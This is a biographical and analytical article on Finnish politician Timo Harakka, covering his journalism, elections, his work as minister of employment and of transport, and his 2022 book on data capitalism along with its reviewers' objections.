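# Timo Harakka: career as journalist, author, member of parliament and minister in Finland

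## Journalism, books and election to parliament, up to 2019

Timo Harakka (born 31 December 1962) is a Finnish journalist, author and politician. He has sat in the Finnish parliament since 22 April 2015 for the Social Democratic Party (SDP), the country's main centre-left party. According to his official Parliament of Finland profile, *Timo Harakka*, he was Minister of Employment from 6 June to 9 December 2019 and Minister of Transport and Communications from 10 December 2019 to 20 June 2023. Since 28 June 2023 he has been vice-chair of the Committee for the Future, a permanent parliamentary committee that examines long-term change, including technology. There he concentrates on the governance of AI, the data economy and communications technology, according to his Rise of AI speaker profile, *MP Timo Harakka*.

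Harakka was 52 when he took his seat in parliament. Before that, he had worked for more than thirty years as a journalist, author and television producer, according to the OECD's *Timo Harakka*, a biographical note from his time as minister.

### How Finland elects and governs

Finnish voters elect the 200 members of parliament every four years. Each voter writes down the number of one candidate rather than choosing a whole party list. The vote helps the candidate's party win seats in the district and helps the candidate compete with others on the same list.

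In a Finnish parliamentary election, officials credit a party's most popular candidate in each district with the party's total vote there, the next with half of it, the third with a third, and so on. If the party's candidates collect 60,000 votes in total, the top three are credited with 60,000, 30,000 and 20,000. Officials then rank the candidates of all parties in the district by these figures and give the seats to the highest. The party's total therefore determines how many seats it gets, and personal votes determine which of its candidates fill them. A newcomer has to win more personal votes than others in his own party, some of them sitting members, so being known to voters already is a considerable advantage.

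No party comes near a majority, so governments are coalitions. The leader of the largest party normally opens the negotiations. The parties agree on a programme and divide the ministries, and parliament elects the prime minister. A prime minister depends on the coalition partners as well as on his or her own party. Antti Rinne, the Social Democrat who led the first government Harakka served in, resigned in December 2019 after the Centre Party, a key partner, lost confidence in him, the German broadcaster DW reported.

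Ministers also negotiate and adopt EU laws in the Council of the EU in Brussels. The Council meets by subject, so transport ministers handle transport and employment ministers handle employment. The Finnish minister for each subject speaks and votes for Finland. Most laws need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, as well as the agreement of the European Parliament. The Finnish parliament influences the national position through its Grand Committee, which handles EU matters. Ministers appear before the committee ahead of Council meetings, and its members tell them what position they want Finland to take. Harakka sat on the committee for years before he appeared before it as a minister.

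### Student papers, a Green weekly and Yle

Harakka was born in Helsinki and grew up in Äänekoski, an industrial town in central Finland. His first senior post in journalism was editor-in-chief of *Jyväskylän Ylioppilaslehti*, the students' union paper at the nearby University of Jyväskylä. He later became managing editor of *Ylioppilaslehti*, its counterpart at the University of Helsinki. Urho Kekkonen, who edited *Ylioppilaslehti* in the 1920s, also went into politics and was president of Finland from 1956 to 1982.

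He next edited *Vihreä Lanka*, a paper that had ties to the Green League, which competes with the Social Democratic Party (SDP) for some of the same urban voters. The members' directory of the Parliament of Finland (2015) also lists him as an entrepreneur from 1987 onwards, alongside his other jobs.

Harakka worked as a journalist and producer at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, from 1997 to 2014. He hosted three television programmes there: *Musta laatikko* ("Black Box"); *Pressiklubi* ("Press Club"), a studio discussion in which journalists discussed the week's news; and *10 kirjaa* ("10 Books"), a programme about books. He also wrote columns for the news weekly *Suomen Kuvalehti*, the business magazine *Talouselämä* and *Helsingin Sanomat*, the country's largest daily newspaper.

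While at Yle, he also completed a master of arts in theatre and drama at the Theatre Academy in Helsinki in 2005. The degree was unusual for someone who later became his party's budget spokesperson, a role for which his books and columns had prepared him.

The publisher calls Harakka an "award-winning journalist" in its text for *Datacapitalism in the World of Crises*, the English edition of his book on the data economy, but doesn't name a prize. The *Timo Harakka* page in the bibliographic database literarybibliography.eu lists 17 people as main authors of publications about him, with two items each by Simo Sipola and Johanna Sumuvuori.

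### Five books

Harakka published five books before he entered parliament, and the Parliament of Finland directory gives their titles and years:

- *S-Markiisi de Salaman vuodet* (1986)
- *Spagettivatikaani* ("Spaghetti Vatican", 1995)
- *Viemärirotta* ("Sewer Rat", 1998)
- *Luoton loppu* ("The End of Credit", 2009)
- *Suuri kiristys* ("The Great Squeeze", 2014)

*Luoton loppu* appeared eleven years after *Viemärirotta* and dealt with a different subject. The OECD note describes the last two of the five books, *Luoton loppu* and *Suuri kiristys*, as works on the international economy. *Luoton loppu* came out the year after the banking collapse of autumn 2008, when banks had largely stopped lending to each other. *Suuri kiristys* followed after several years of debt crisis in the euro area, during which governments had cut spending and raised taxes. Both titles play on words. *Luotto* means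 credit in banking and trust in everyday speech. *Kiristys* means both tightening, as of a belt or a budget, and extortion.

### Two elections in two years

In 2014 Harakka published *Suuri kiristys*, left Yle and stood for the SDP in the European Parliament election. That year he also obtained a chamber of commerce certificate as an approved company board member.

Finland elects its members of the European Parliament from a single nationwide district, which had 13 seats that year. The SDP won two of them, but Harakka's 22,839 votes were not enough for a seat. He became a substitute, next in line if one of the party's elected members gave up their seat.

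In the parliamentary election of April 2015 he won a seat in Uusimaa, the populous district that surrounds Helsinki, with 5,497 votes. The drop from 2014 is weak evidence about his popularity, because only Uusimaa residents could vote for him this time, rather than anyone in Finland, and they had far more candidates to choose from.

The election put the SDP in opposition. Juha Sipilä of the Centre Party formed a centre-right government with the conservative National Coalition Party and the nationalist Finns Party. The government planned to cut spending and labour costs. Harakka became the Social Democratic group's finance and budget spokesperson, so he had to present the party's case against the government's budgets. This was a prominent job for a first-term member, and it suited him because he had just published a book on the international economy.

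The committees he sat on in 2015 dealt with similar subjects. According to the Parliament of Finland directory, he was a full member of the Grand Committee and an alternate on the Finance Committee. He was also an alternate on the Committee for the Future, then chaired by Carl Haglund, a former defence minister. He joined that committee when he entered parliament, eight years before he became its vice-chair.

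### The leadership contest of 2016–2017

Antti Rinne had led the SDP since May 2014, when he narrowly unseated Jutta Urpilainen. Until then he had chaired Trade Union Pro. Heikki Jokinen (2014), in *Antti Rinne becomes Social Democratic Party leader*, described it as the largest Finnish union for clerical employees in the private sector, with 130,000 members.

In late 2016 Rinne announced that he wanted a second term. Attention turned to Antti Lindtman, the chair of the party's parliamentary group, as a possible challenger. Lindtman told reporters in Hyvinkää that the day belonged to Rinne and that he would announce his own plans by Independence Day, 6 December, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. He did not stand. On 15 December Harakka, a backbencher with less than two years in parliament, entered the race. Tytti Tuppurainen, also a member of parliament, was the third candidate.

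Harakka explained his reasons on MTV's breakfast programme, *Huomenta Suomi*. He said the SDP had to get beyond opposing the current government and think about the next one, whether or not the party would be part of it. By the spring 2019 election, he said, it needed a credible programme that would let voters believe Finland could move safely into the 2020s under Social Democratic leadership. MTV Uutiset reported him as saying that Rinne led an opposition party, whose task was of course to oppose, and that he himself wanted to think further ahead.

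Harakka said some surveys had found that only 14 percent of Finns saw the SDP as a force that renewed society. He rounded this to one in eight, though it is closer to one in seven. He called the figure alarming for a party that had been reforming Finland for 110 years, and he named the eight-hour working day and the comprehensive school among its achievements. He suggested that the party had perhaps drifted onto a side track, but he did not criticise its traditional aims.

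The three candidates held similar policy positions. In the last week of the campaign they debated work on the same programme, and MTV Uutiset summarised the debate. The centre-right wanted pay and conditions to be settled more often at company level, with less weight on binding national agreements. All three candidates thought the labour market needed reform, but none accepted that binding terms of employment were Finland's problem.

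They differed over where to start. Rinne defended the system of collective agreements, which he said already left plenty of room for local bargaining, and rejected the idea that weaker pay and conditions would bring a better future. Tuppurainen attacked the government's 2015 decision to restrict the right to day care for children whose parents were not working or studying full time. She argued that it kept parents of small children, especially women, from looking for work.

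Harakka said that employment would rise if child-care leave were reformed. This leave lets a parent stay at home until a child turns three, and mothers use it far more than fathers. He also pointed to people over 50, whose employment rate in Finland was several percentage points lower than in Sweden, and said that people had to be able to cope with working for longer. He wanted to look into giving employees a larger role in corporate governance, so that employees and companies would trust each other. These proposals went beyond opposition to the government, though they hardly amounted to a different party line. Harakka and Rinne both thought the government's target of a 72 percent employment rate could be reached without pay cuts, but Tuppurainen disagreed.

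Delegates to the party congress in Lahti voted on 4 February 2017, 51 days after Harakka's announcement. Rinne won with 281 of the 495 votes (56.8 percent), ahead of Harakka with 159 (32.1 percent) and Tuppurainen with 55 (11.1 percent), according to *2017 Social Democratic Party of Finland leadership election*, which takes the count from a report by Terhi Toivonen of Yle.

Rinne finished 67 votes ahead of his two challengers combined, and the headline of Toivonen's report included "strong mandate". Harakka lost clearly, but nearly a third of the delegates preferred him, a first-term member, to the sitting leader, and he received almost three times as many votes as Tuppurainen.

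### The election of 2019

The parliamentary election of 14 April 2019 was the test Harakka had set for the party. With nearly all votes counted, the SDP came first with 17.7 percent, ahead of the Finns Party on 17.5, the National Coalition Party on 17 and the Centre Party on 13.8, according to DW's *Finland*. The Social Democrats were the largest party for the first time since 1999. Rinne then had to build a majority coalition, and Socialist International's *Election win for SDP Finland* (2019) noted that the result opened the way to the first Social Democratic prime minister since 2003.

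The election result only partly supports Harakka's warning of two years earlier. The party had campaigned against the outgoing government's austerity, a stance close to the one he had wanted it to abandon. It won, but by 0.2 percentage points, and its share of the vote was little more than a point above the 16.5 percent it received in 2015. Most of the change in the ranking of the leading parties came from the collapse in support for the Centre Party, which had led the outgoing government.

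Harakka kept his seat in Uusimaa. Rinne presented his government on 6 June and included both colleagues who had tried to replace him, with Tuppurainen as minister for European affairs and Harakka as minister of employment.

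## Two ministries, 2019–2023

### The employment target

The appointment surprised Harakka, according to *Timo Harakka's challenge*, a September 2019 portrait in the Nordic Labour Journal. The Social Democrats had first offered the post to Antti Lindtman, who declined for family reasons. The journal described the 2017 leadership campaign as crucial to Harakka's rise in the party, though some at the congress had found his speeches competent but mostly empty.

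Rinne's government wanted to raise the employment rate, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have a job, from 72.4 percent to 75 percent by the end of 2023. It calculated that this would require about 60,000 more people in work than the Ministry of Finance had forecast that spring. Ministers had set spending and taxes so that public finances would balance in 2023 if employment reached the target and the world economy developed normally.

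The economy was already slowing. The Ministry of Finance expected growth of about 1 percent a year and the employment rate to peak at 73 percent, according to Radio Canada International's *Finnish Parliament debates Rinne govt’s first budget proposal*. The government gave itself until autumn 2020 to show that it had decided on measures to add 30,000 jobs, half of the total.

Harakka chaired the group of ministers in charge of reaching the target. At its first meeting, on 26 July 2019, the group set up seven task forces on employment services, pay subsidies and benefits, people with partial work ability, skills, labour migration, labour law, and local bargaining. Unions, employers' organisations and the Federation of Finnish Enterprises had seats on all seven, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Ministerial Working Group on Promoting Employment starts its work* (2019).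 Reforms prepared this way start with wide support if the parties agree, but the method is slow, and unions and employers wanted very different things on local bargaining.

### Measures in the 2020 budget

The first measures came in the budget for 2020. In a memo to parliament on 17 October, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2019), where Harakka was one of two ministers, listed these additions:

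| Measure | Total | Of which in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay subsidies and related services | €65 million | €13 million |
| Employment offices | €51 million | €11 million |
| Training for jobseekers | €9 million | €4 million |
| Completing the employment offices' digital services | – | €10 million |
| Programme for people with partial work ability (two ministries) | €33 million | €10 million |
| Trial of a recruitment subsidy for small and medium-sized firms | €14 million (2020–2021) | – |

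A pay subsidy covers part of the wages when an employer hires an unemployed person. In its August draft, Harakka's ministry sought €297 million for employment and business services, including an extra €17 million for pay subsidies, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Ministerial Working Group on Promoting Employment continues to plan employment measures* (2019). By December these figures had fallen to €273 million and €10 million, though the total was still €29 million higher than in 2019.

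The programme for people with partial work ability served those whose health or disability limits the work they can do. Among disabled and chronically ill people, 17.4 percent of unemployment cases became long-term, compared with 9.7 percent among all unemployed people. The employment ministry's share for 2020 was €5.5 million. Most of this, €3.9 million, funded trials of new services. Another €1 million paid for 20 more coordinators in employment offices, and €0.5 million went towards creating jobs for this group through public procurement.

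At the same time, more than 40 percent of the workplaces that had looked for workers reported trouble finding suitable ones. According to the ministry's memo, the biggest obstacle for small and medium-sized firms was a lack of skills. A pay subsidy does little for an employer who cannot find a qualified applicant, so the task forces on skills and migration mattered as much as the subsidy money.

### The end of the activation model

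The previous government's "activation model" cut unemployment benefit by 4.65 percent for jobseekers who did too little paid work, training or other approved activity. Unions had gone on strike over it. Rinne's government promised to abolish the model, but the Centre Party, which had led the previous government, insisted that effective measures to raise employment be in place first.

In early July 2019 Harakka said the government could drop the activation model immediately because it had not improved employment. He wanted to replace it with a "genuinely activating model" built on better employment services, according to *The long and winding road of the failed activation model* (2019) by STTK, one of Finland's three union confederations.

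His claim slightly overstated the evidence. A preliminary report by VATT, the state's economic research institute, had found no clear positive effect, and fuller results were not due until October. But 62.4 percent of the employment office managers and specialists in the report, who ran the system, wanted to scrap it.

Aino-Kaisa Pekonen of the Left Alliance, the minister of social affairs and health, was responsible for the repeal, and her ministry drafted the law. The benefit cuts ended on 1 January 2020, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Activation model to be repealed at the beginning of 2020* (2019). By then Harakka had left the employment post. His group of ministers had begun discussing a replacement in August but had not finished it.

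### Unions, employers and the opposition

The three union confederations welcomed the budget but wanted more (Jokinen 2019, *Finnish Trade union confederations see the planned state budget as a step*). Ilkka Kaukoranta, chief economist of SAK, the largest of them, called the extra money for employment services modest compared with the need. STTK calculated that Finland would have to triple its pay subsidies to reach the Nordic level. Akava, which represents professional and managerial staff, wanted to end the rule that lets officials refuse work permits to people from outside the EU and the European Economic Area when workers are available in Finland.

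Employers doubted that the measures would add up to 60,000 jobs. Pinomaa (2019), writing for the employers' confederation EK, told parliament's Finance Committee that the target still lacked concrete decisions, a gap worth €1.9 billion to public finances in 2023. He also argued that the government had so far reduced employment. He estimated that abolishing the activation model's cuts and raising basic benefits would eliminate at least 10,000 jobs, while raising the age at which older unemployed people could stay on benefits until retirement would add just under 5,000.

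The Federation of Finnish Enterprises (Suomen Yrittäjät) objected to the emphasis on pay subsidies. Its statement to parliament, *Lausunto vuoden 2020 talousarviosta ja julkisen talouden suunnitelmasta vuosille 2020-2023* (2019), cited research finding that subsidised jobs in private firms did little for workers' later earnings or the length of their employment, and that those in the public sector did even less. The federation argued that firms hire when they need someone, usually with or without a subsidy. It wanted more local bargaining and easier dismissal, but it supported the recruitment subsidy trial, provided that only firms with at most two or three employees could take part.

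According to the Parliament of Finland, Mia Laiho of the opposition National Coalition Party used similar figures. She cited a calculation by parliament's information service that the budget's tax and benefit changes would reduce employment by 5,000, and put the total at about 10,000 once the end of the activation model was included. The Social Democrat Tarja Filatov replied that the higher age limit for older unemployed people would offset the 5,000. The information service had also left out spending on education, whose effect on jobs takes longer to appear and is harder to calculate.

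In October, Harakka had said that faster work permits and a reform of pay subsidies could bring results quickly, while better skills and jobs for people with partial work ability would take longer, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Minister of Employment Harakka* (2019). His officials and the Ministry of Finance were still estimating the effect of each measure. The employers had a fair point, because four months after taking office the government could not say how many jobs its measures would create.

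### The fall of Rinne's government

The Centre Party's break with Rinne in December 2019 grew out of a dispute at the state-owned postal company Posti, which wanted to move 700 sorters to a subsidiary with a cheaper collective agreement. The postal workers went on strike and other transport unions joined them, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Tuula Haatainen new Finnish Minister of Employment*. After Rinne resigned, the same five parties stayed in government under Sanna Marin with the same programme.

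Harakka's successor, Tuula Haatainen, praised his "determined" work when she presented the ministry's budget to parliament on 18 December. She listed most of his programme as unfinished (Parliament of Finland, *Underpunkt i budgeten PR 85/2019 rd*, 2019). The government had chosen 20 municipalities for further planning of a local employment services trial. It still had to reform pay subsidies, start the programme for people with partial work ability and launch the recruitment subsidy trial, planned for the second half of 2020.

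Marin's government made its larger employment decisions in autumn 2020. NordenBladet reported that the government expected these and earlier measures together to create 31,000–36,000 jobs. The estimate combines the work of two ministers, so it is weak evidence of what Harakka achieved. He had organised the preparatory work and secured some funding for it, but he left the post before the government made the difficult choices about benefits and bargaining.

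### The EU presidency and the AI course

Finland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2019, so Harakka and Pekonen shared the chair of its meetings on employment and social affairs. On 24 October they chaired the meeting that adopted conclusions on the "economy of wellbeing", the idea that people's welfare should guide economic policy and also benefits the economy. The Finnish ministers wanted the EU to give welfare more weight when it coordinates national economic policies, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Council of Ministers*. Council conclusions are political statements and are not legally binding.

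Harakka chaired his last meeting of EU employment ministers on 10 December 2019, the day he changed ministries. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) still lists him as minister for employment. The ministers adopted conclusions on gender equality and on health and safety at work.

At that meeting, Finland also announced that it would give other EU countries *Elements of AI*, a free online course on the basics of artificial intelligence, in all the EU's official languages. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor had created the course, which requires no knowledge of programming. The plan was worth more than €1.5 million, according to the University of Helsinki (2019). Its goal was to teach 1 percent of EU citizens, about five million people, by the end of 2021.

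Harakka presented the plan publicly, saying it would "give a boost to the digital leadership of Europe", Silicon Republic reported. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, which he shared with the minister of economic affairs, paid for it. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor designed the course. Harakka's role was to announce the offer and chair the meeting where Finland made it. By April 2021, Finland had published the course in 22 EU countries, beginning with Latvia in May 2020, according to the university's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries*.

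### Transport and communications

Harakka took over the Ministry of Transport and Communications from Marin, who had led it until she became prime minister. The ministry prepares laws and budgets for roads, railways, shipping, aviation, telecommunications, post and broadcasting. Two agencies do much of the practical work. The Finnish Transport Infrastructure Agency maintains the state's roads, railways and waterways, and Traficom issues licences and supervises transport and telecoms companies. Tytti Tuppurainen, his former rival for the party leadership, became responsible for the state's ownership of companies such as Posti.

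The pandemic reached Finland within three months. In March 2020 the government restricted passenger traffic across the borders. The Ministry of the Interior was responsible for border control, while Harakka's ministry had to keep freight moving. Most of Finland's foreign trade goes by sea, some of it on ferries that depend on passenger income. When the ferries lost their passengers, the state paid shipping companies to keep important routes open.

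Travel companies complained that the border restrictions were too strict and lasted too long. In February 2021 the European Commission asked Finland and five other countries to justify their limits on free movement. The Finnish government defended its restrictions as protection against new variants of the virus.

In April 2021 the government presented Finland's first national transport system plan, covering 2021–2032. The plan was meant to keep priorities stable from one government to the next, because roads and railways take longer to build than the four years between elections. Under the plan, basic maintenance would receive about €1.4 billion a year from 2025 to reduce a large backlog of repairs. However, parliament still decides the funding each year. That same month the government agreed on spending cuts, a large share of them in transport.

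Finland auctioned frequencies for fast 5G mobile networks in June 2020. The three national operators, Elisa, Telia and DNA, paid €21 million in total. A law in force since January 2021 allows the authorities to order equipment removed from critical parts of a network if it endangers national security. The law applies to any manufacturer and does not name Huawei, the Chinese company at the centre of the debate in other countries.

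Harakka also handled a dispute about Yle, where he had worked for 17 years. Commercial publishers had complained to the European Commission that Yle's publicly funded online articles competed unfairly with newspapers. An amendment in force since August 2022 requires Yle to link most of its written journalism to video or audio, with exceptions such as short news items. Journalists criticised the restriction. The ministry argued that the change would align the law with EU state aid rules and settle the complaint.

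### EU digital laws

Harakka's ministry handled much of Finland's work on EU data legislation. The Data Governance Act, adopted in May 2022, sets rules for reusing protected public-sector data and for companies that act as intermediaries in data sharing. The Data Act, which the Commission proposed in February 2022, gives users of connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, rights to the data those products generate. The Council agreed on its negotiating position in March 2023. Harakka took part in most of the Council's work on the law but left office a week before the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal on 27 June 2023.

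The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, Harakka's former ministry, led Finland's preparatory work on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As minister of communications, Harakka took part in the negotiations as one of the Council's telecommunications ministers, who adopted their position in December 2022, but he was not in charge of the Finnish position.

### The ITU election and the digital index

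In 2022 Harakka campaigned for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, to become secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards. Her opponent was Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months before the vote, and the United States and Russia also disagreed about how much control governments should have over the internet.

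Bogdan-Martin won on 29 September 2022 with 139 of 172 votes and became the first woman to lead the agency. Each member state has one vote, so Finland's support cannot explain such a large margin.

That summer Finland also came first in the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, ahead of Denmark and the Netherlands. The index combined statistics on people's digital skills, internet connections, companies' use of digital technology, and online public services. Harakka's ministry had the most influence over connections, where Finland was weakest relative to other countries. Schools, companies and other ministries had more influence over the rest. Finland had already come first in 2019, before he joined the government, so he can take some credit for keeping it in first place but little for its rise.

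## The book on data capitalism, 2022

The Helsinki publisher Siltala released Harakka's sixth book, the 168-page *Datakapitalismi kriisien maailmassa* ("Data Capitalism in a World of Crises"), in 2022. He was then minister of transport and communications, and EU governments were negotiating the Data Act. Harakka later put an English version on his website, and Siltala released it as an e-book, *Data Capitalism in a world of crises*, in August 2023. His Rise of AI profile gives 2023 as the book's publication year.

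Much of the material comes from Harakka's work as a minister. He writes about Davos, a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Paris and ABBA's 3D concert in London. In the 2023 review *Datakapitalismin uhka ja lumo*, the media scholar Kaarina Nikunen says Harakka's most important source is Sitra, a public innovation fund that answers to the Finnish parliament.

Harakka writes that hardly anyone asks him about data policy when he campaigns. In *Alipolitisoituneen datakapitalismin arvokas analyysi ajassamme* (2023), Jukka Mäkinen, a professor at Estonian Business School, took this as a sign of how little political attention the subject gets in Finland. He considered the book a valuable opening to a thin debate.

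### How data capitalism works

Harakka defines data capitalism as an economy in which collecting, using and controlling data is at the core of all business. He regards data as the most valuable capital of the era and thinks those who control it gain economic, social and political power. The publisher's blurb gives the example of a refrigerator that records what a family buys and when they eat. The manufacturer can earn more from this information than from the appliance.

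The German writer Thomas Ramge (2019) had already used the term "datacapitalism" in slides for a United Nations trade and development meeting, where he also proposed making companies share data. Other researchers prefer Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", which means making money by monitoring and influencing people's behaviour. Mäkinen noted that Harakka had picked the milder term.

Harakka attributes four economic features to data capitalism:

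- **Exponential growth.** A service that doubles its users every year has 1,024 times as many after ten years. Regulators who wait for clear evidence of harm may find that the company has become many times larger in the meantime.
- **Network effects.** A service becomes more useful as more people join it. Rintamäki (2024), in *Alustataloutta kesyttämässä*, gives the example of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. It has the most jobs on offer, and freelancers who leave lose the ratings they have built up there. Harakka concludes that the winner takes everything.
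- **Competition to close markets.** Companies try to shut rivals out altogether, and market leadership is not enough for them. Harakka's phrase for their methods translates roughly as "wither, crush or swallow".
- **Capital spent on capturing markets.** Investors fund years of losses so that a company can take over a market, and profits and dividends have to wait. A tax on profits then raises little money for public services.

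The features reinforce each other. If only one company can win, it makes sense to lose money for years to become that company, and investors will fund the losses.

However, the winner's position is less secure than Harakka's account suggests. Critics often cite Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 as examples of a company buying up its rivals, but TikTok still became a major competitor. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the government's claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, held an illegal monopoly. The fourth feature also fits Uber, which lost money for years, better than it fits Google and Meta, which make very large profits. In their case, governments worry more about which countries they report those profits in.

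Harakka also compares data with oil. Both become more valuable after processing, and control over either brings power. But unlike oil, the same data can be used by any number of people at the same time. A company that shares its data still has it, although it may lose the advantage of being the only one with it. This matters for Harakka's later proposals, because a company loses much less by sharing data than it would by giving up oil.

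### Casino, barracks and people's home

Harakka describes three forms of data capitalism. He calls the American form the casino, because the winner takes the whole pot. The Chinese form is the barracks, where the state uses data to control its citizens. The European form is the people's home (*kansankoti*), which aims for equal citizenship. Swedish Social Democrats made this term famous in the 1920s to describe a society that treats all its members as a good family would. Harakka used the casino and barracks labels again in 2024.

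Sitra similarly contrasts a Chinese model in which everything belongs to the government, a market-driven American model, and a European model based on individual rights. Harakka's version is easier to remember and more openly political. It centres the European model on the welfare state rather than on the individual's permission to use data, as Sitra does.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the casino and the barracks describe what Harakka thinks already exists, while the people's home is mostly an aim. Mäkinen suspected that Europe was less united than the name implied and that other variants might be developing elsewhere. Europe also has few large platforms. According to Rintamäki, only 15 percent of the world's platform companies are based there, so European governments mostly write rules for foreign companies. These rules can still work because large companies often adapt to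 EU law to keep access to the market.

Harakka places this rivalry in the context of the financial crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He describes a declining belief that trade makes countries safely dependent on each other, and a move towards a "cold economic war". He explains the EU's reliance on competition law through ordoliberalism, a German school of thought in which the state sets and enforces the rules that keep markets competitive.

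### Artificial intelligence and the Dutch benefits cases

The chapter on AI is about who uses the technology and for what purpose. Harakka asks why governments and companies have so often used AI to control, monitor or discriminate against people, and why it has not yet been used on a large scale to give people more freedom. He also looks for positive examples, though Mäkinen remarked that they may not be easy to find.

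Harakka gives particular attention to the quality of the data that AI systems learn from. If officials have investigated one group of benefit recipients more often than others, they will have found more fraud in that group, even when people in other groups cheat just as often. A system trained on these records will rate the group as riskier and send investigators back to it, and their findings will seem to confirm the rating.

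His main example of the damage is from the Netherlands. Nikunen summarises it as the SyRI case, in which the authorities demanded repayments from tens of thousands of people on mere suspicion and used ethnic profiling. Her summary combines two separate cases:

- **SyRI** was a system that linked personal data from different public bodies and flagged people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities used it in a small number of neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life.
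- **The childcare benefits scandal** involved the Dutch tax administration, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. Its risk model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The repayments and the profiling that Nikunen describes were both part of the childcare benefits scandal. Both cases support Harakka's warning about biased or excessive use of data, but they fit his three models poorly, because a European welfare state was using data to control its own citizens, much as he says happens in the barracks.

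Harakka also worries that people will find it harder to tell true from false. He connects this to the algorithms that select what people see on social media and to the decline of rational public debate. In the blurb, the publisher warns that AI creates an increasingly convincing false reality and that disinformation on Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok can even kill. Harakka wrote the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, after which anyone could produce fluent false text in seconds.

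### His view of EU rules and Gaia-X

Harakka helped negotiate several of the EU laws he writes about. Oskari Onninen, reviewing the Finnish edition in *Suomen Kuvalehti*, praised him for explaining them clearly. These laws have two aims that can conflict. Wong-Toropainen, in *The Role of EU data regulations in building trust in digital services*, describes five recent acts as attempts to make more data available while protecting fundamental rights such as privacy.

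According to Nikunen, Harakka sees the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, as contradictory. Harakka also thinks the debate about privacy and individual rights is partly misplaced, because it distracts from the power that data gives companies over society as a whole.

He considers the Digital Services Act a successful compromise between regulating content and protecting free speech. The act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and to explain why they remove posts. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create for society. He made this judgement before the rules applied. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, and US officials attacked the decision as censorship. The fine concerned misleading verification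 marks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the removal of posts, so it is weak evidence against his judgement.

He was much less positive about Gaia-X, a project that Germany and France started so that companies could share data and cloud services under common European rules. He found it partly incomprehensible and unrealistic. Gaia-X has produced standards and certificates but no European rival to the large American cloud companies, which still dominate the European market. It never aimed to build such a company, but many of its supporters had hoped it would make Europe more independent than it has.

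### The trust economy

Harakka's alternative to the casino and the barracks is a "trust economy", built on openness, equality and interoperability. Interoperability means that different systems can work together, as when one hospital can read another's records. He wants to combine the welfare state with advanced technology and let data move freely across borders. He makes three main proposals.

Harakka treats sharing data for public use as a general duty of companies. A mobile operator's records of how people move around a city, for example, could help officials plan bus routes, and the operator would keep its own copy. Such a duty would require rules on trade secrets and on data that can identify individuals. The Data Act, which the EU adopted in 2023, is narrower and lets public bodies demand data from companies only when they have an exceptional need, such as an emergency.

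**The state would sell data to fund public services.** This fits poorly with the policy of the government he served in. In April 2022 that government published a resolution on using and opening up public data, *Valtioneuvoston periaatepäätös tiedon hyödyntämiseksi ja avaamiseksi*, which Rissanen and Lahti (2022) prepared at the Ministry of Finance. EU law also leaves little room for sales. Public bodies must give away certain valuable datasets, such as maps and weather data, and the Data Governance Act allows only cost-based fees for protected data. Prices high enough to fund services would also be hardest on small companies, which have the least money to spend on data.

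**Large platforms would pay tax on their turnover.** Sales to local customers are harder to move abroad than profit, which is what corporate tax applies to. An international company can reduce the profit it reports in a country by paying a sister company abroad for the use of software or a brand.

A hypothetical platform sells €400 million of advertising in Finland and, after payments to a sister company, reports a Finnish profit of €8 million. Finland's 20 percent corporate tax raises €1.6 million. A 3 percent turnover tax, the rate France introduced for large digital companies in 2019, would raise €12 million. At these rates, the turnover tax raises more than corporate tax whenever the reported profit is below 15 percent of sales.

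An online shop that also had sales of €400 million and a profit of €8 million, but had spent the rest on goods and wages, would owe €12 million in tax, more than its entire profit. France therefore limits its tax to certain digital services and to companies with very large sales. Platforms can also pass part of the tax on to local advertisers, as Google has done by adding a surcharge to advertisements in several countries with such taxes.

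### The reviewers' objections

Nikunen preferred the critical first half of the book to the second, in which Harakka imagines Finland leading the data economy with the help of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. She found some of this close to a declaration of faith. In her view, he treats digitalisation almost entirely as a good thing and never asks whether collecting data constantly and everywhere is necessary.

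This criticism is a little harsh on Harakka's analysis, which discusses greed for data and whether its use is sustainable, but it is fair to his proposals. If companies and the state collected more data, companies could share more and the state could sell more, and a turnover tax is the same however much data a company gathers. Mäkinen suggested considering a tax on surveillance itself, much as governments tax pollution, because citizens bear the harm and the companies do not. Rintamäki took up the idea and thought the EU or the US federal government could introduce one. The tax would give companies a reason to collect less, but someone would first have to decide how to measure surveillance.

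Mäkinen also objected to Harakka's view of privacy, arguing that individual rights are central to the question of power in a liberal democracy. The Dutch example supports this argument, because opponents of SyRI used the right to private life to defeat a powerful state system in court. Harakka does not dismiss individual control altogether, since he draws on MyData, a movement that began in Finland and wants individuals to decide who may use data about them.

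Mäkinen's complaint that the book neglects political power is less convincing. He wanted more political theory, for instance on the libertarian ideas behind American technology companies, and more on ownership as a way to limit their power. But he also praised Harakka's account of a lunch in France where European ministers met representatives of these companies during Russia's war. Harakka uses the lunch to ask what happens when private companies run infrastructure that a democracy depends on. He describes political power at some length, though he explains its sources mostly in economic terms.

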